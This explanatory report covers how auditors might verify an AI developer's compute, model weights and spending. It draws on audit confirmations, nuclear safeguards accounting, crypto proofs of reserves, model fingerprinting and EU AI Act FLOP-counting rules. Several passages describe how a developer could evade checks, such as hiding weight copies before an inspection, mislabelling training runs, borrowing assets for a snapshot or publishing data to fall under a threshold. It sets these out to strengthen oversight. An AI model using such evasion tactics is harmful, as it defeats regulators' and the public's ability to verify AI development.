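If a company keeps goods in someone else's warehouse, the auditor can ask the warehouse what it holds. A written answer sent directly to the auditor is called a *confirmation*. The PCAOB ordinarily expects one. If the goods are a significant share of the company's assets, the auditor must do more, such as attending a count at the warehouse or obtaining an independent accountant's report on the warehouse's controls. The FRC lets the auditor request confirmation, carry out an inspection or other procedures, or do both. It suggests going beyond confirmation if the warehouse's integrity is in doubt.

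Developers rent much of their compute, so confirmations from cloud providers would be an obvious way to check it. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, requires the auditor to choose what to confirm, send the request and receive the answer without going through the company. An answer given by phone doesn't count, and if an answer goes to the company by mistake, the auditor must ask for it again.

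The wording of the request matters too. A *positive* request asks for a reply in every case, while a *negative* one asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. Silence after a negative request might mean that the recipient agrees or that nobody opened the letter, so negative requests are never sufficient alone. The PCAOB considers that a positive request may be more reliable if it is a blank form, which leaves the recipient to fill in the figure. A busy clerk who is asked "Do you rent 10,000 chips to this developer?" may tick "yes" without checking, but has to look up the answer to "How many chips do you rent to this developer?" However, fewer people reply to blank forms.

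An auditor who gets no usable reply needs other evidence. For money that a customer owes, the PCAOB suggests looking at later payments, shipping documents, purchase orders or contracts. Companies use much the same documents for matching, so an auditor can often reconstruct a transaction even if the customer never answers. Some assets have no outside custodian to ask, which is one of the difficulties in auditing cryptocurrency.

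### A confirmation that went to the wrong address

Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa, collapsed in July 2012 after its founder, Russell Wasendorf Sr., had deceived auditors and regulators for years. The firm claimed to hold more than $200 million of customers' money at US Bank, but the account contained only about $5 million. Wasendorf forged the bank statements and put his own post office box address on them. When auditors and regulators mailed confirmation requests to that address, he filled in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and sent the form back.

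Direct contact gave no protection in this case because the replies didn't come from the bank. The forged replies were signed and came from the address on the request, so they would not have shown the signs of interception that the PCAOB now lists, such as a missing signature or a reply from a different address. The fraud worked because that address came from a document the company had supplied. The PCAOB's current standard requires auditors to determine that their requests are properly addressed. Anyone who had looked up the bank's address independently would probably have caught the fraud.

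The fraud ended when the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, switched to confirming balances electronically with the banks, which left Wasendorf no form to intercept. Separation of duties might have exposed him much earlier. He had the genuine bank statements delivered to him unopened, so nobody else at the firm could compare them with its books.

An auditor who asks a cloud provider about a developer should therefore get the contact details from the provider. She should also find out whether the person who answers can see the provider's usage records or is only repeating what the developer told him.

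### Drawing a boundary around nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries with safeguards agreements don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The operator of each nuclear plant measures the material and keeps the accounts. A national authority collects these accounts and reports to the IAEA, whose inspectors independently verify the reports. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares this system to auditing at a bank. In this comparison, the national authority does some of the work of an internal auditor, and the IAEA does the work of an external auditor.

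Separation of duties also applies to tracking nuclear material. The IAEA says that the national authority should be independent of anyone who operates nuclear facilities or promotes nuclear energy. The authority may also require a plant to keep its accounting staff separate from its operations staff.

The accounts cover a *material balance area*, a space with a defined boundary. The operator must be able to determine how much material crosses the boundary in each transfer and, when necessary, how much is inside. Most plants are a single area, but a large one may have several. Dividing a plant makes losses easier to locate but requires more measurements.

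According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), a country can ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors can then compare what goes in with what comes out, without needing the details of the process. AI developers also have trade secrets, so an auditor might be able to offer them a similar arrangement, as long as she can measure everything that crosses the boundary.

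Two plants may disagree about the weight of the same shipment. Suppose one sends 40.0 kg and the other weighs it at 39.8 kg. The receiving plant first records the sender's figure, then reports a *shipper/receiver difference* of 0.2 kg as a separate entry. Because the plant records the difference instead of replacing one figure with the other, an inspector could see if the same sender's shipments were always light.

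### Seals and cameras

The IAEA supplements the accounts with *containment and surveillance*, mainly seals and cameras. After measuring the contents of a container, an inspector can close it with a uniquely identifiable seal. If the seal is genuine and intact at the next visit, she has good reason to rely on the earlier measurement. Cameras can show whether anyone moved or opened containers between visits.

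Cameras and seals help inspectors check that an operator's records are complete, though they don't physically stop a determined thief. An operator may measure everything that leaves through the main gate while someone carries material out through a side door. A camera or seal on the side door gives the inspector evidence that this didn't happen.

The IAEA also explains how accounting differs from physical protection, such as guards and vaults, which can prevent theft only by the routes it covers. Accounting prevents theft only by deterring it, but in principle it detects a loss by any route, because it involves checking only whether all the material is still there. The more people use the material, the less a vault helps and the more important the accounts become. This assumes that nobody has tampered with the accounts.

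### Material unaccounted for

At intervals the operator takes stock of everything in the area and compares the result with the accounts. The difference is *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the *book inventory*, the amount that should be there. If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and removes 35 kg, its book inventory is 105 kg. If staff then measure 104 kg, the MUF is 1 kg. The MUF is negative when staff measure more material than the book inventory.

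The significance of a 1 kg MUF depends on the kind of plant. Some plants store or use only separate, identifiable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. Their MUF should be zero, and the U.S. Department of Energy's glossary entry *Material unaccounted for* treats any other result as a sign of a problem, such as an accounting mistake. Plants that process powders, liquids or gases nearly always have some MUF, because no measurement is exact and some material gets stuck in the equipment.

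For these plants, the operator and the inspectors compare the MUF with its uncertainty, which they calculate by combining the uncertainties of the opening stock, receipts, removals and closing stock. In the example, suppose each of the four has a standard deviation of 0.2 kg and the errors are independent. The standard deviation of the MUF is then √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4 kg, so a MUF of 1 kg is 2.5 standard deviations from zero.

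If nothing were missing and the errors followed a normal distribution, material unaccounted for (MUF) of 1 kg or more would occur in only about one in 160 balances. That is unusual enough to investigate. The chance that this plant has lost material also depends on how common losses are, because an agency that checked 160 honest plants would expect about one such result. The result therefore doesn't mean that there is a 159 in 160 chance of theft.

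Auditors have several innocent explanations to rule out. A clerk may have entered a shipment twice or forgotten some waste. A badly calibrated scale may give readings that are always too low, so the errors aren't independent and the true uncertainty is larger than 0.4 kg. Material may also have stayed in pipes and filters, which the IAEA calls *hold-up*. Hold-up is hard to measure, and operators sometimes recover it only when they dismantle the plant. According to the IAEA, MUF is "not in itself an indication that diversion has occurred", but it gives an estimate of how much might have been available to divert.

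A small MUF doesn't prove that nothing is missing either. Suppose the plant investigates whenever the MUF reaches 1 kg. Someone who takes exactly 1 kg has an even chance of escaping notice, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. Someone who takes 0.2 kg triggers an investigation only about 2% of the time.

Taking 0.2 kg in each of ten periods would add up to 2 kg. Adding up the MUF for all ten periods makes this loss easier to detect, because each period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock, so errors in measuring it cancel out. Under the same assumptions, the total has a standard deviation of about 0.94 kg. The 2 kg loss is a little over two standard deviations, which is suspicious but still below the plant's threshold of 2.5.

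The calculation also depends on measuring the closing stock independently. If the operator works it out by subtracting removals from the opening stock and receipts, the MUF is always zero, even if material is missing. A developer could make the same mistake with chip-hours by recording any leftover hours as "idle".

At large plants, the measurement uncertainty can also exceed the amount of material needed for a bomb. The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects when different kinds of plant close their material balance, for example 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for separate waste stores. For a balance of 1,000 kg of plutonium, 1% is 10 kg, which is more than the 8 kg the agency uses as its rough threshold for one bomb. Even an honest and competent operator couldn't rule out a loss of that size from the annual balance alone.

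One response is to close the balance more often. Under what the IAEA calls *near real time accountancy*, the operator keeps detailed, continually updated records of the material and the uncertainty of each measurement, and makes them available to inspectors. Each balance then covers less material, and inspectors can look into a discrepancy while the people involved still remember what happened. If the operator can't measure material inside running equipment, it must estimate the amount by a documented method and state the uncertainty.

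## Why are digital assets harder to track than physical ones?

Stock counts and nuclear material balances assume that an object is missing from the shelf if someone takes it, that it will still be there next month if nobody does, and that an inspector can usually recognise it. Each of these assumptions fails for at least one of an AI developer's resources. A thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place. Chip-hours are gone by the time an auditor arrives. A budget entry gives an inspector only an amount and a label to check. Cryptocurrency is a useful test case because auditors have spent years trying to establish who controls it, with mixed results.

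### A copy leaves no gap

If a thief takes one server from a warehouse that holds 1,130, the next count gives 1,129, but if he copies a model's weights, the developer still has the file. Suppose a developer starts the year with six copies, makes two more and deletes one. An inspector expects seven copies and finds seven, even if a thief has made another and stored it elsewhere.

Auditing model weights lacks the main strength of nuclear accounting, because checking that every copy is still there doesn't show whether another has leaked. The developer has to rely on access controls and network monitoring, which protect only the routes they cover.

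An auditor could search every server the developer owns and correctly count the copies of the model weights, but still miss a copy on a machine that belongs to someone else. Her search could therefore prove the register wrong by finding an unregistered copy, but it couldn't prove that the register is complete.

Compute is harder to duplicate because it comes from chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board contrasts chips, which their owner can physically control, with data and algorithms, which people can easily copy and share. A chip that is fully occupied with one job can't do another at the same time. Money in a bank account can't be spent twice either, because the bank deducts each payment from the balance. However, a developer could still report the same spending twice, for example by including the same $10 million of model testing in its safety report and in a separate report on product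 quality. Checking the bank balance wouldn't reveal this, because the money only left the account once.

### Yesterday's chip-hours are gone

Unlike an unsold server, unused computing time can't be kept for later. A developer with 1,000 chips has 24,000 chip-hours a day and loses any it doesn't use that day. An auditor can count the chips, but a chip that trained a secret model in March looks the same in December as one that stood idle.

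An auditor can't work out past compute use from a later count, as she could with stock, because heavy use in March leaves no shortage in December. She also can't go back and measure use during hours that the developer recorded as idle.

Past use leaves traces, such as job logs, cloud invoices, meter readings and checkpoints, but each covers only part of what happened, and traces can disappear. If a developer deletes its detailed job logs after 90 days to save storage, an auditor who comes once a year will find logs for only the last three months. She and the developer would need to agree before the year begins on which records it will keep.

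### A label is not the work

Suppose a developer's accounts contain the line "Safety research, $4 million". An auditor can check the amount and the date by tracing the payments to salaries and cloud bills, but the label is somebody's judgement about what the work was for. She could check the label on a box in a warehouse by opening the box. The research may have ended months ago, so she has to reconstruct what was done from code, reports and conversations with staff.

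Nuclear inspectors can detect a false label on a container of plutonium by measuring what is inside. Auditors of AI developers have a harder task because no instrument can measure whether an experiment was safety research.

### When are two files the same model?

The nearest equivalent of a server's serial number for a file is a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that gives the same result. An auditor can therefore check that a copy matches the registered original without taking the weights away.

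But changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, so a hash can show that a file has been altered but can't identify it as a slightly altered copy of a particular model. If an engineer splits a 140-gigabyte model with 70 billion weights into ten files, each file has its own hash, and none resembles the original. Compressing the model by *quantisation*, which means storing the weights less precisely, also changes the hash. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) gives the example of going from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. A little extra training changes the hash too. After any of these changes, the model may behave almost exactly as before.

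Developers have good reasons to do all three, so a new hash isn't evidence of wrongdoing. But a list of hashes can't identify a modified copy unless the developer has registered that exact version.

Researchers are trying to identify models by how they work. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ran 250 fixed knowledge questions through 32 models whose weights are public. They recorded which words each model's internal state pointed to most strongly, then measured how much two models' lists overlapped, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). A model compressed to 8 bits scored 0.92 against its original. At 4 bits the score fell to between 0.82 and 0.85, while the highest score between different models in the calibration set was 0.81. A heavily compressed copy is therefore hard to tell from a similar but separate model.

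In the same study, models that developers had trained separately on identical data scored 0.48, higher than the 0.39 for models fine-tuned from a shared base. Correcting for differences in vocabulary brought the scores closer, to 0.35 and 0.33. The method seems to pick up shared training data as well as shared weights, so an auditor couldn't treat a high score alone as proof of copying.

Other methods may do better. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared several after common modifications. One that relies on the model's parameters gave a similarity score near zero after pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. The paper's own method gave scores close to 1 for every fine-tuned model. These results are encouraging, but the modifications were ordinary ones, and a thief who knew how the fingerprint worked could try to design others to defeat it.

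*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models by the internal pattern behind their refusals of harmful requests. This fingerprint survives quantisation, fine-tuning and merging with another model, but it is vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training. Someone who steals a model to misuse it would probably want to remove the refusals, and might defeat the fingerprint by accident in doing so.

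All these methods need access to the suspect model, so they could help an auditor decide whether a file she has found is an altered copy, but not help her find one.

### Who writes the log?

A job log is much weaker evidence than a nuclear inspector's seal, because the developer's software writes the log on the developer's machines, and the developer's administrators may be able to edit it.

The PCAOB considers information from inside a company more reliable when the company has effective controls over it, including general controls over its computer systems. For an AI developer, these controls would include limits on who can change the job scheduler or delete its records. If the important records exist only in electronic form, testing individual entries alone may not give an auditor enough evidence, in which case the auditor must also test the controls.

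A developer can make its log harder to alter by including in each entry the hash of the previous one. If someone later changes entry 500 out of 10,000, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. An administrator with full control could recalculate the remaining hashes in seconds, so this helps only if somebody outside the company regularly receives the latest one. If an auditor gets it on 31 March, the developer can't change the first quarter's entries without the auditor noticing. The hash doesn't reveal what the jobs were, so sending it needn't expose trade secrets.

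However, a chain of hashes protects only what the developer chose to record. If the developer labels a training run as customer service when it starts, the chain will preserve the false label. The chain also stays intact if the developer never logs a job.

Outside measurements can help reveal large jobs that a developer left out of its log, because the logged jobs shouldn't account for all the power used. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters and monitors of the data traffic between chips that could detect tampering and send their readings to a remote inspector. These devices can't show what the chips were computing, though. Future chips might be able to produce proof of what they computed, but expert estimates for such hardware-based verification range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". For now, a log whose hashes go to an outsider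 and a meter that the developer doesn't control would be more convincing together than either alone.

### How an exchange proves it has the coins

A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin exists as entries in a public ledger, the *blockchain*, which shows how much each address holds. To spend the coins at an address, a person needs its *private key*, a secret number. Many customers leave their coins with an exchange, which holds the keys for them.

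Like model weights, a cryptocurrency private key is information that anyone with access can copy. Coins are easier to track than weights in one respect, because the ledger prevents anyone from spending the same coin twice. If a thief uses a stolen key, everyone can see the coins move, but running a stolen model creates no comparable public record.

Large exchanges, including Binance, Kraken and OKX, publish *proofs of reserves* to reassure customers that their coins are still there. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) explains that the exchange commits to a list of customers' balances, proves that they add up to no more than a stated total, and proves that it holds at least that much.

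The list usually takes the form of a *Merkle tree*, a way of combining many hashes into one. Suppose an exchange owes Alice 5 coins, Bob 3, Carla 4 and Dev 8. In a design by Maxwell and Todd, it would build the tree as follows:

1. It records each customer's balance separately at the bottom of the tree.
2. It pairs Alice's record with Bob's and creates an entry above them that contains a hash of both records and their total, 8. It does the same for Carla and Dev, whose total is 12.
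3. It combines these two entries into a single one at the top, with a new hash and a total of 20, and publishes it.

To check her balance, Alice asks for Bob's record and the combined entry for Carla and Dev. She adds 5, 3 and 12, recalculates the hashes, and compares the result with the published entry. If the exchange had left her out or reduced her balance, the two wouldn't match. Even with a million customers, she would need only about 20 entries.

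Alice learns Bob's balance this way. Binance avoids this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which can show that a total is correct without revealing the balances. But most customers can't check such a proof themselves, and *LPOR* (2026) counts this among its main limitations.

The exchange still has to show that it has 20 coins. *A ZK-SNARK based Proof of Assets Protocol for Bitcoin Exchanges* (2022) describes the straightforward method, which is to sign digitally with the private key for every address. Only someone with the key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. If the auditor chooses a random message that morning for the exchange to sign, the exchange can't reuse an old signature.

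### What the signature can't prove

The signature shows that the exchange had the key when it signed, but a former employee might have it too. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Public Company Audits Involving Crypto Assets* (2023) warns that access to a key "does not necessarily imply ownership" and that several parties may have access to the same coins. Two exchanges could sign with the same key and both claim the coins.

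The staff's answer is to test how the company creates and protects its keys, including whether it separates the duties involved. But PCAOB inspectors found cases in which the auditor had done nothing to establish that the company controlled its crypto assets. Similarly, a developer could prove that it has a model's weights by running the model, but to find out whether anyone else has them, an auditor would need to examine who has had access to the files since training began.

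Signatures don't reveal debts either. Suppose the exchange owes its customers 20 coins but has only 12. It borrows 8 on 30 June, signs for all 20 and returns the loan the next day. Every signature is genuine and every customer's balance is in the tree, but the loan appears nowhere because it isn't a customer balance. Mohamed and Karame point out that exchanges have typically published proofs at long intervals, such as monthly, which makes this trick easy. More frequent proofs would make it harder, but under most existing schemes customers would have to check their balances each time.

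The PCAOB's *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023) warns investors about borrowed assets and states that proof of reserve reports are not audits and give no meaningful assurance. In some engagements the exchange's management chooses the procedures, and the outside firm reports only what it found by following them.

An AI developer could hide unregistered copies of its model weights by moving them to a disconnected drive the day before an inspection and restoring them the day after. It could also inflate its safety staff by transferring product engineers to the safety team for the week of the count. An auditor can make both harder by arriving unannounced and checking records for the whole audit period.

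Mohamed and Karame also found a weakness in relying on customers to catch omissions. Earlier researchers had argued that only a small share of customers, such as 0.05%, needed to check their balances. If an exchange changed 10,000 balances to zero and each customer had a 0.05% chance of checking, the probability that nobody would notice would be below 1%. But the exchange can choose customers who have agreed not to check. Such a customer lets the exchange record her balance as zero, and in return it promises to pay her before another customer if money runs short. She risks very little, because she can still check her balance later and complain as if she were a victim.

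They propose requiring the customer's signature for every change. Alice's balance could then fall to zero only if she signed a withdrawal, and she couldn't later deny signing it. In AI audits too, an outside party's silence is weak evidence if that party gains from the omission, as a cloud provider with a stake in the developer might.

### The guidance is still unfinished

American accountants don't yet have settled rules for any of this. The PCAOB's two documents from 2023 give staff views and aren't binding. In November 2026, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* still listed guidance on the reliability of evidence about digital assets as something staff were considering, and gave no publication date.

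The AICPA, the main professional body for American accountants, offers more practical guidance in its *Accounting for and auditing of Digital Assets practice aid* (2026). The aid is non-authoritative, and only members can download it. The latest update, announced on 25 August (AICPA, 2026), adds chapters on stablecoin issuers and on auditing revenue from cryptocurrency mining, but only reorganises the advice on existence and rights. According to the Center for Audit Quality (2025), members of a PCAOB advisory group want any future PCAOB guidance to start from this aid. In its description of a training course, *Auditing Digital Assets* (2026), the AICPA still calls evidence of existence and rights one of the more complex challenges in the area.

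### Where digital records are better

Digital records also have advantages. Two hashes can be compared exactly, whereas a nuclear plant has to allow for measurement error. Timestamps make it easy to divide a job between two quarters. A program could also check every job in a year, find hours with no entries and flag any chip that appears to have run two full-capacity jobs at once. PCAOB amendments on this kind of computer-assisted analysis cover how auditors should investigate the items it flags (Federal Register, 2024). They also stress controls over information technology, since even a test of every entry gives a false result if the log is false.

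Anyone can read a blockchain's full record of transactions, and no single company controls it. But the record doesn't show who owns each address, and PCAOB staff warn that a company may leave some of its addresses out of its accounts.

Compute is likely the easiest of the three resources to audit because chips and data centres are physical. An auditor can count the chips and read their serial numbers, and the count limits how much computing they could have done. For example, 10,000 chips can't provide more than 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, whatever the developer's usage log shows. The limit applies only to chips the auditor knows about, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could rent capacity in other countries to avoid checks. There is no similar limit on the number of copies of a file, such as a model's weights.

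The table compares the properties that matter most to an auditor.

| Property | Goods | Nuclear material | Compute | Model weights | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does theft leave a gap? | Yes | Yes, though measurement error can hide a small one | Yes for stolen chips; unauthorised use may look like idle time | No, if the thief makes a copy | Yes, in the bank balance |
| Can an auditor inspect it later? | Usually | Yes | Chips yes, past chip-hours no | Yes, unless someone deletes the file | Balances yes; past spending only through records |
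| How can she identify it? | Serial number or inspection | Physical measurement | Serial numbers for chips, traces for past jobs | Hash for exact copies; less certain methods for altered ones | Account, amount and date |
| How exact is the check? | Exact for countable items | Limited by measurement error | Exact for chips, less so for their use | Exact for a known copy; no total for unknown ones | Exact for amounts, a judgement for purpose |
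| Who outside may have a record? | Supplier, customer or warehouse | Other plants and the national authority | Cloud provider or electricity supplier | Often nobody | Bank or supplier |

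## How is a developer's use of compute measured?

An auditor can count a developer's chips, but the count only gives a ceiling on how much computing the developer did. Engineers estimate the FLOP used for a particular model either from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips it ran on and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain both methods in an annex. The arithmetic is simple, but finding trustworthy inputs is harder, and agreeing on which operations to count is harder still.

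### Estimating from the model

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In the *forward pass*, the model uses its parameters (another name for its weights) to predict the next token. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In the *backward pass*, the training program works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four more. For a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters for every token, this gives:

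training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The formula leaves out *attention*, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, which takes more compute as texts get longer. This omission rarely matters much. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the formula with a fuller calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the fuller calculation 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. The gap would be wider for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

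Wrong inputs can cause far larger errors. Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. If the invented model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, an auditor who entered all 400 billion would overestimate its compute tenfold. The token count should also include repeats. One model in the Commission's annex went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its token count is 10 trillion.

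An auditor can count the parameters in a saved checkpoint, but she needs the training logs to find out how many tokens the developer trained the model on. Developers may also consider the design of the model and the size of its data set more sensitive than their hardware figures.

### Estimating from the hardware

The second method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak rate per chip × utilisation

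Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the job achieves. Suppose the invented model trained for 1,000 hours (3.6 million seconds) on 25,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At full speed the chips could have performed 9 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% utilisation they performed 3.6 × 10²⁵, the same as the model-based estimate.

Chips never reach their peak rate for long, because they have to wait for data from memory and for the results of earlier calculations. Erben and colleagues say that utilisation, the share of the peak rate that chips achieve, is normally 20% to 60% for language models. An estimate of compute therefore depends heavily on the utilisation assumed. In one example, the European Commission assumes 50% utilisation for a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The same chip-hours would give 2.6 × 10²³ at 20% and 7.9 × 10²³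 at 60%.

The peak rate is easier to look up, but it depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally at any precision, so the auditor needs to know which format the developer used and when it changed. If a developer trained in 8-bit numbers and measured utilisation against the 8-bit peak, an auditor who entered the 16-bit peak would calculate half the true compute.

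### Work that the formula doesn't count

During the forward pass, the chips produce intermediate results called *activations*, which they need again in the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard most of them and repeat the forward pass to recompute them.

If the developer of the invented model repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, and the total they execute rises to 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model-based estimate stays at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP because the numbers of parameters and training tokens don't change.

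Utilisation therefore has two meanings. If the run still takes 1,000 hours, the chips execute 53% of the operations they could have performed at full speed, which engineers call *hardware FLOP utilisation*. The operations in the formula make up only 40% of that full-speed capacity, which is *model FLOP utilisation*. The Commission says developers need not count the recomputation, so the 40% figure fits its rules better. But its formula specifies only average "GPU utilisation" (a GPU is the most common type of AI chip), so two auditors could reasonably enter different numbers.

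Engineers usually calculate model FLOP utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens the model processes per second by six times the number of parameters, then dividing by the chips' combined peak rate. Putting that result into the hardware formula reproduces the model-based estimate, so it isn't an independent check. If the developer falsely reports 10 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, both methods give 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the implied utilisation of 27% looks normal.

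Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates and investigate large differences. Comparing them is a good check only if the utilisation figure is measured separately, for example by counters on the chips, because otherwise the two estimates agree automatically.

### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or knowing that it will. It then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the July 2026 amendments left the rules for these models on their original timetable. The Commission uses a much lower threshold to help decide what counts as a general-purpose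 model, based on the roughly 10²³ FLOP needed to train a widely used model with a billion parameters.

The invented model, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, is well above the European threshold for systemic risk and well below the 10²⁶ operations in the Illinois and California laws, whether or not the count includes recomputation. Precise counting matters mainly for models close to a threshold.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, because they expected the lower threshold to cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, so a developer can't be sure of avoiding the obligations by staying just under it.

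### What belongs in the total?

Training a model involves much more than one successful run. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. Erben and colleagues would count only operations that directly update the final model's parameters or create training material that depends on the model's current state. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count more broadly, including all compute the developer uses on the project except for free open resources and work that only reduces risks to society.

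| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned training runs | Not counted if staff only learned from them | Counted | Not counted |
| Exploratory experiments | Not counted | Counted if part of the project, though basic research is a grey area | Not counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Counted | Not counted if other models could reuse the data |
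| Training a teacher model for distillation | Not counted | Counted | Not counted, but running the teacher may be |
| Reinforcement learning | Counted, except for training reward models | Counted | Counted if the training material depends on the model's current state |
| Fine-tuning | Counted | Counted, unless it only reduces risks | Counted |
| Testing the finished model | Not counted | Counted, unless it only reduces risks | Not counted |
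| Starting from another company's open model | Counted | Not counted | Counted, but sometimes only the largest component |

The entry for abandoned runs in the Commission's column is partly an inference. The Commission's list includes research projects and failed experiments with synthetic data, but not a large training run that the developer abandons halfway. If the developer learned something from the run and discarded the weights, the exception seems to apply. If it restarted from a checkpoint of the failed run, the compute used up to that checkpoint is part of the final model's training and should count.

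Casper and colleagues object that exceptions like these are easy to exploit. A developer may train several versions of a model and release the best one, in which case the other versions contributed to the released one. They make the same criticism of guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, because those guidelines leave out both discarded branches and recomputation. Erben and colleagues reply, in effect, that experiments add more to the developer's general knowledge than to any one model, much as published research does.

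Whether to count failed runs depends on what the figure is for. A legal threshold uses compute as a rough guide to what one model can do, and including every failed run may make it a worse guide. An audit of how a company used its chips has to include failed runs because they used the chips too. A developer could therefore properly report 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the Commission while its compute ledger shows twice as much for the same project.

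In *distillation*, a model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger model, known as the teacher. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3 as a warning that reported figures can omit the teacher's training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for this model, but the figure excluded the training of DeepSeek-R1, which had served as a teacher. The Commission's rules also let developers exclude the compute used to train the teacher, but not the compute used to generate private training data for the new model with it.

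The model-based formula is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce attempts before it can learn from them. DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and only about 10¹¹ to train on that move. An auditor who counted only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. The imbalance is smaller for language models, but reinforcement learning is a growing part of their training. Roughly 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute was used for training after the initial run, mostly to improve its reasoning.

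The Commission's annex has no separate rule for reinforcement learning. The attempts that a model makes during this training look like private synthetic data, so the compute used to produce them should count, even if the developer discards them. The annex exempts the training of *reward models*, which score the attempts, but doesn't specify how to treat the compute used to run these models.

Fine-tuning tends to use much less compute than initial training. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much. They suggest that developers needn't track minor items in detail if these add up to less than 20% of the total. This would save work, but it could affect whether a model near a threshold is found to cross it.

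When a developer builds a model from other models, the Commission would add the compute used to train any weights the developer reuses or merges. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into a mixture of experts. The Commission's method gives a total of 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, at 10²⁵ FLOP, because they doubt that the combination is ten times as capable. They admit that a developer could exploit their method by dividing its training among many slightly smaller models.

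Casper and colleagues would not count the compute used to train an open model that a developer downloads free from another company, partly because the amount may be unknown. They suggest an exception for models the developer released in, say, the previous six months. Without this exception, a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and restart its compute count from zero.

The exemption for safety work is also disputed. Casper and colleagues worry that developers would do less safety work if it pushed them over a threshold. Erben and colleagues oppose exempting safety training because, like safety spending, it is often hard to separate from work on capabilities.

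### One model on both sides of a threshold

A smaller hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 14 trillion tokens. Its final run takes 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold of 10²⁵.

Some of its training text came from another private model with 200 billion parameters. That model generated 5 trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best tenth. Generating text needs only forward passes, so generating all 5 trillion tokens took 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer also abandoned an early run and trained a reward model. The table adds up the project's compute under each set of rules, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

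| Item | Amount | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Writing the synthetic text | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | – |
| Abandoned run | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | – |
| Training the reward model | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | – |
| **Total** | | **10.4** | **12.2** | **8.4** |
| **Above 10²⁵ FLOP?** | | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

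Under the Commission's rules, adding the compute used to generate the synthetic text takes this model over the threshold. The Commission counts the nine-tenths of the text that the developer discarded, since the developer had to generate all the samples to find the good ones. Counting only the text that the developer kept would add 0.2 and give a total of 8.6, which is below the threshold.

The same rules don't count synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. Read literally, this exemption would let the developer bring its total back to 8.4 by publishing the text, without changing the model.

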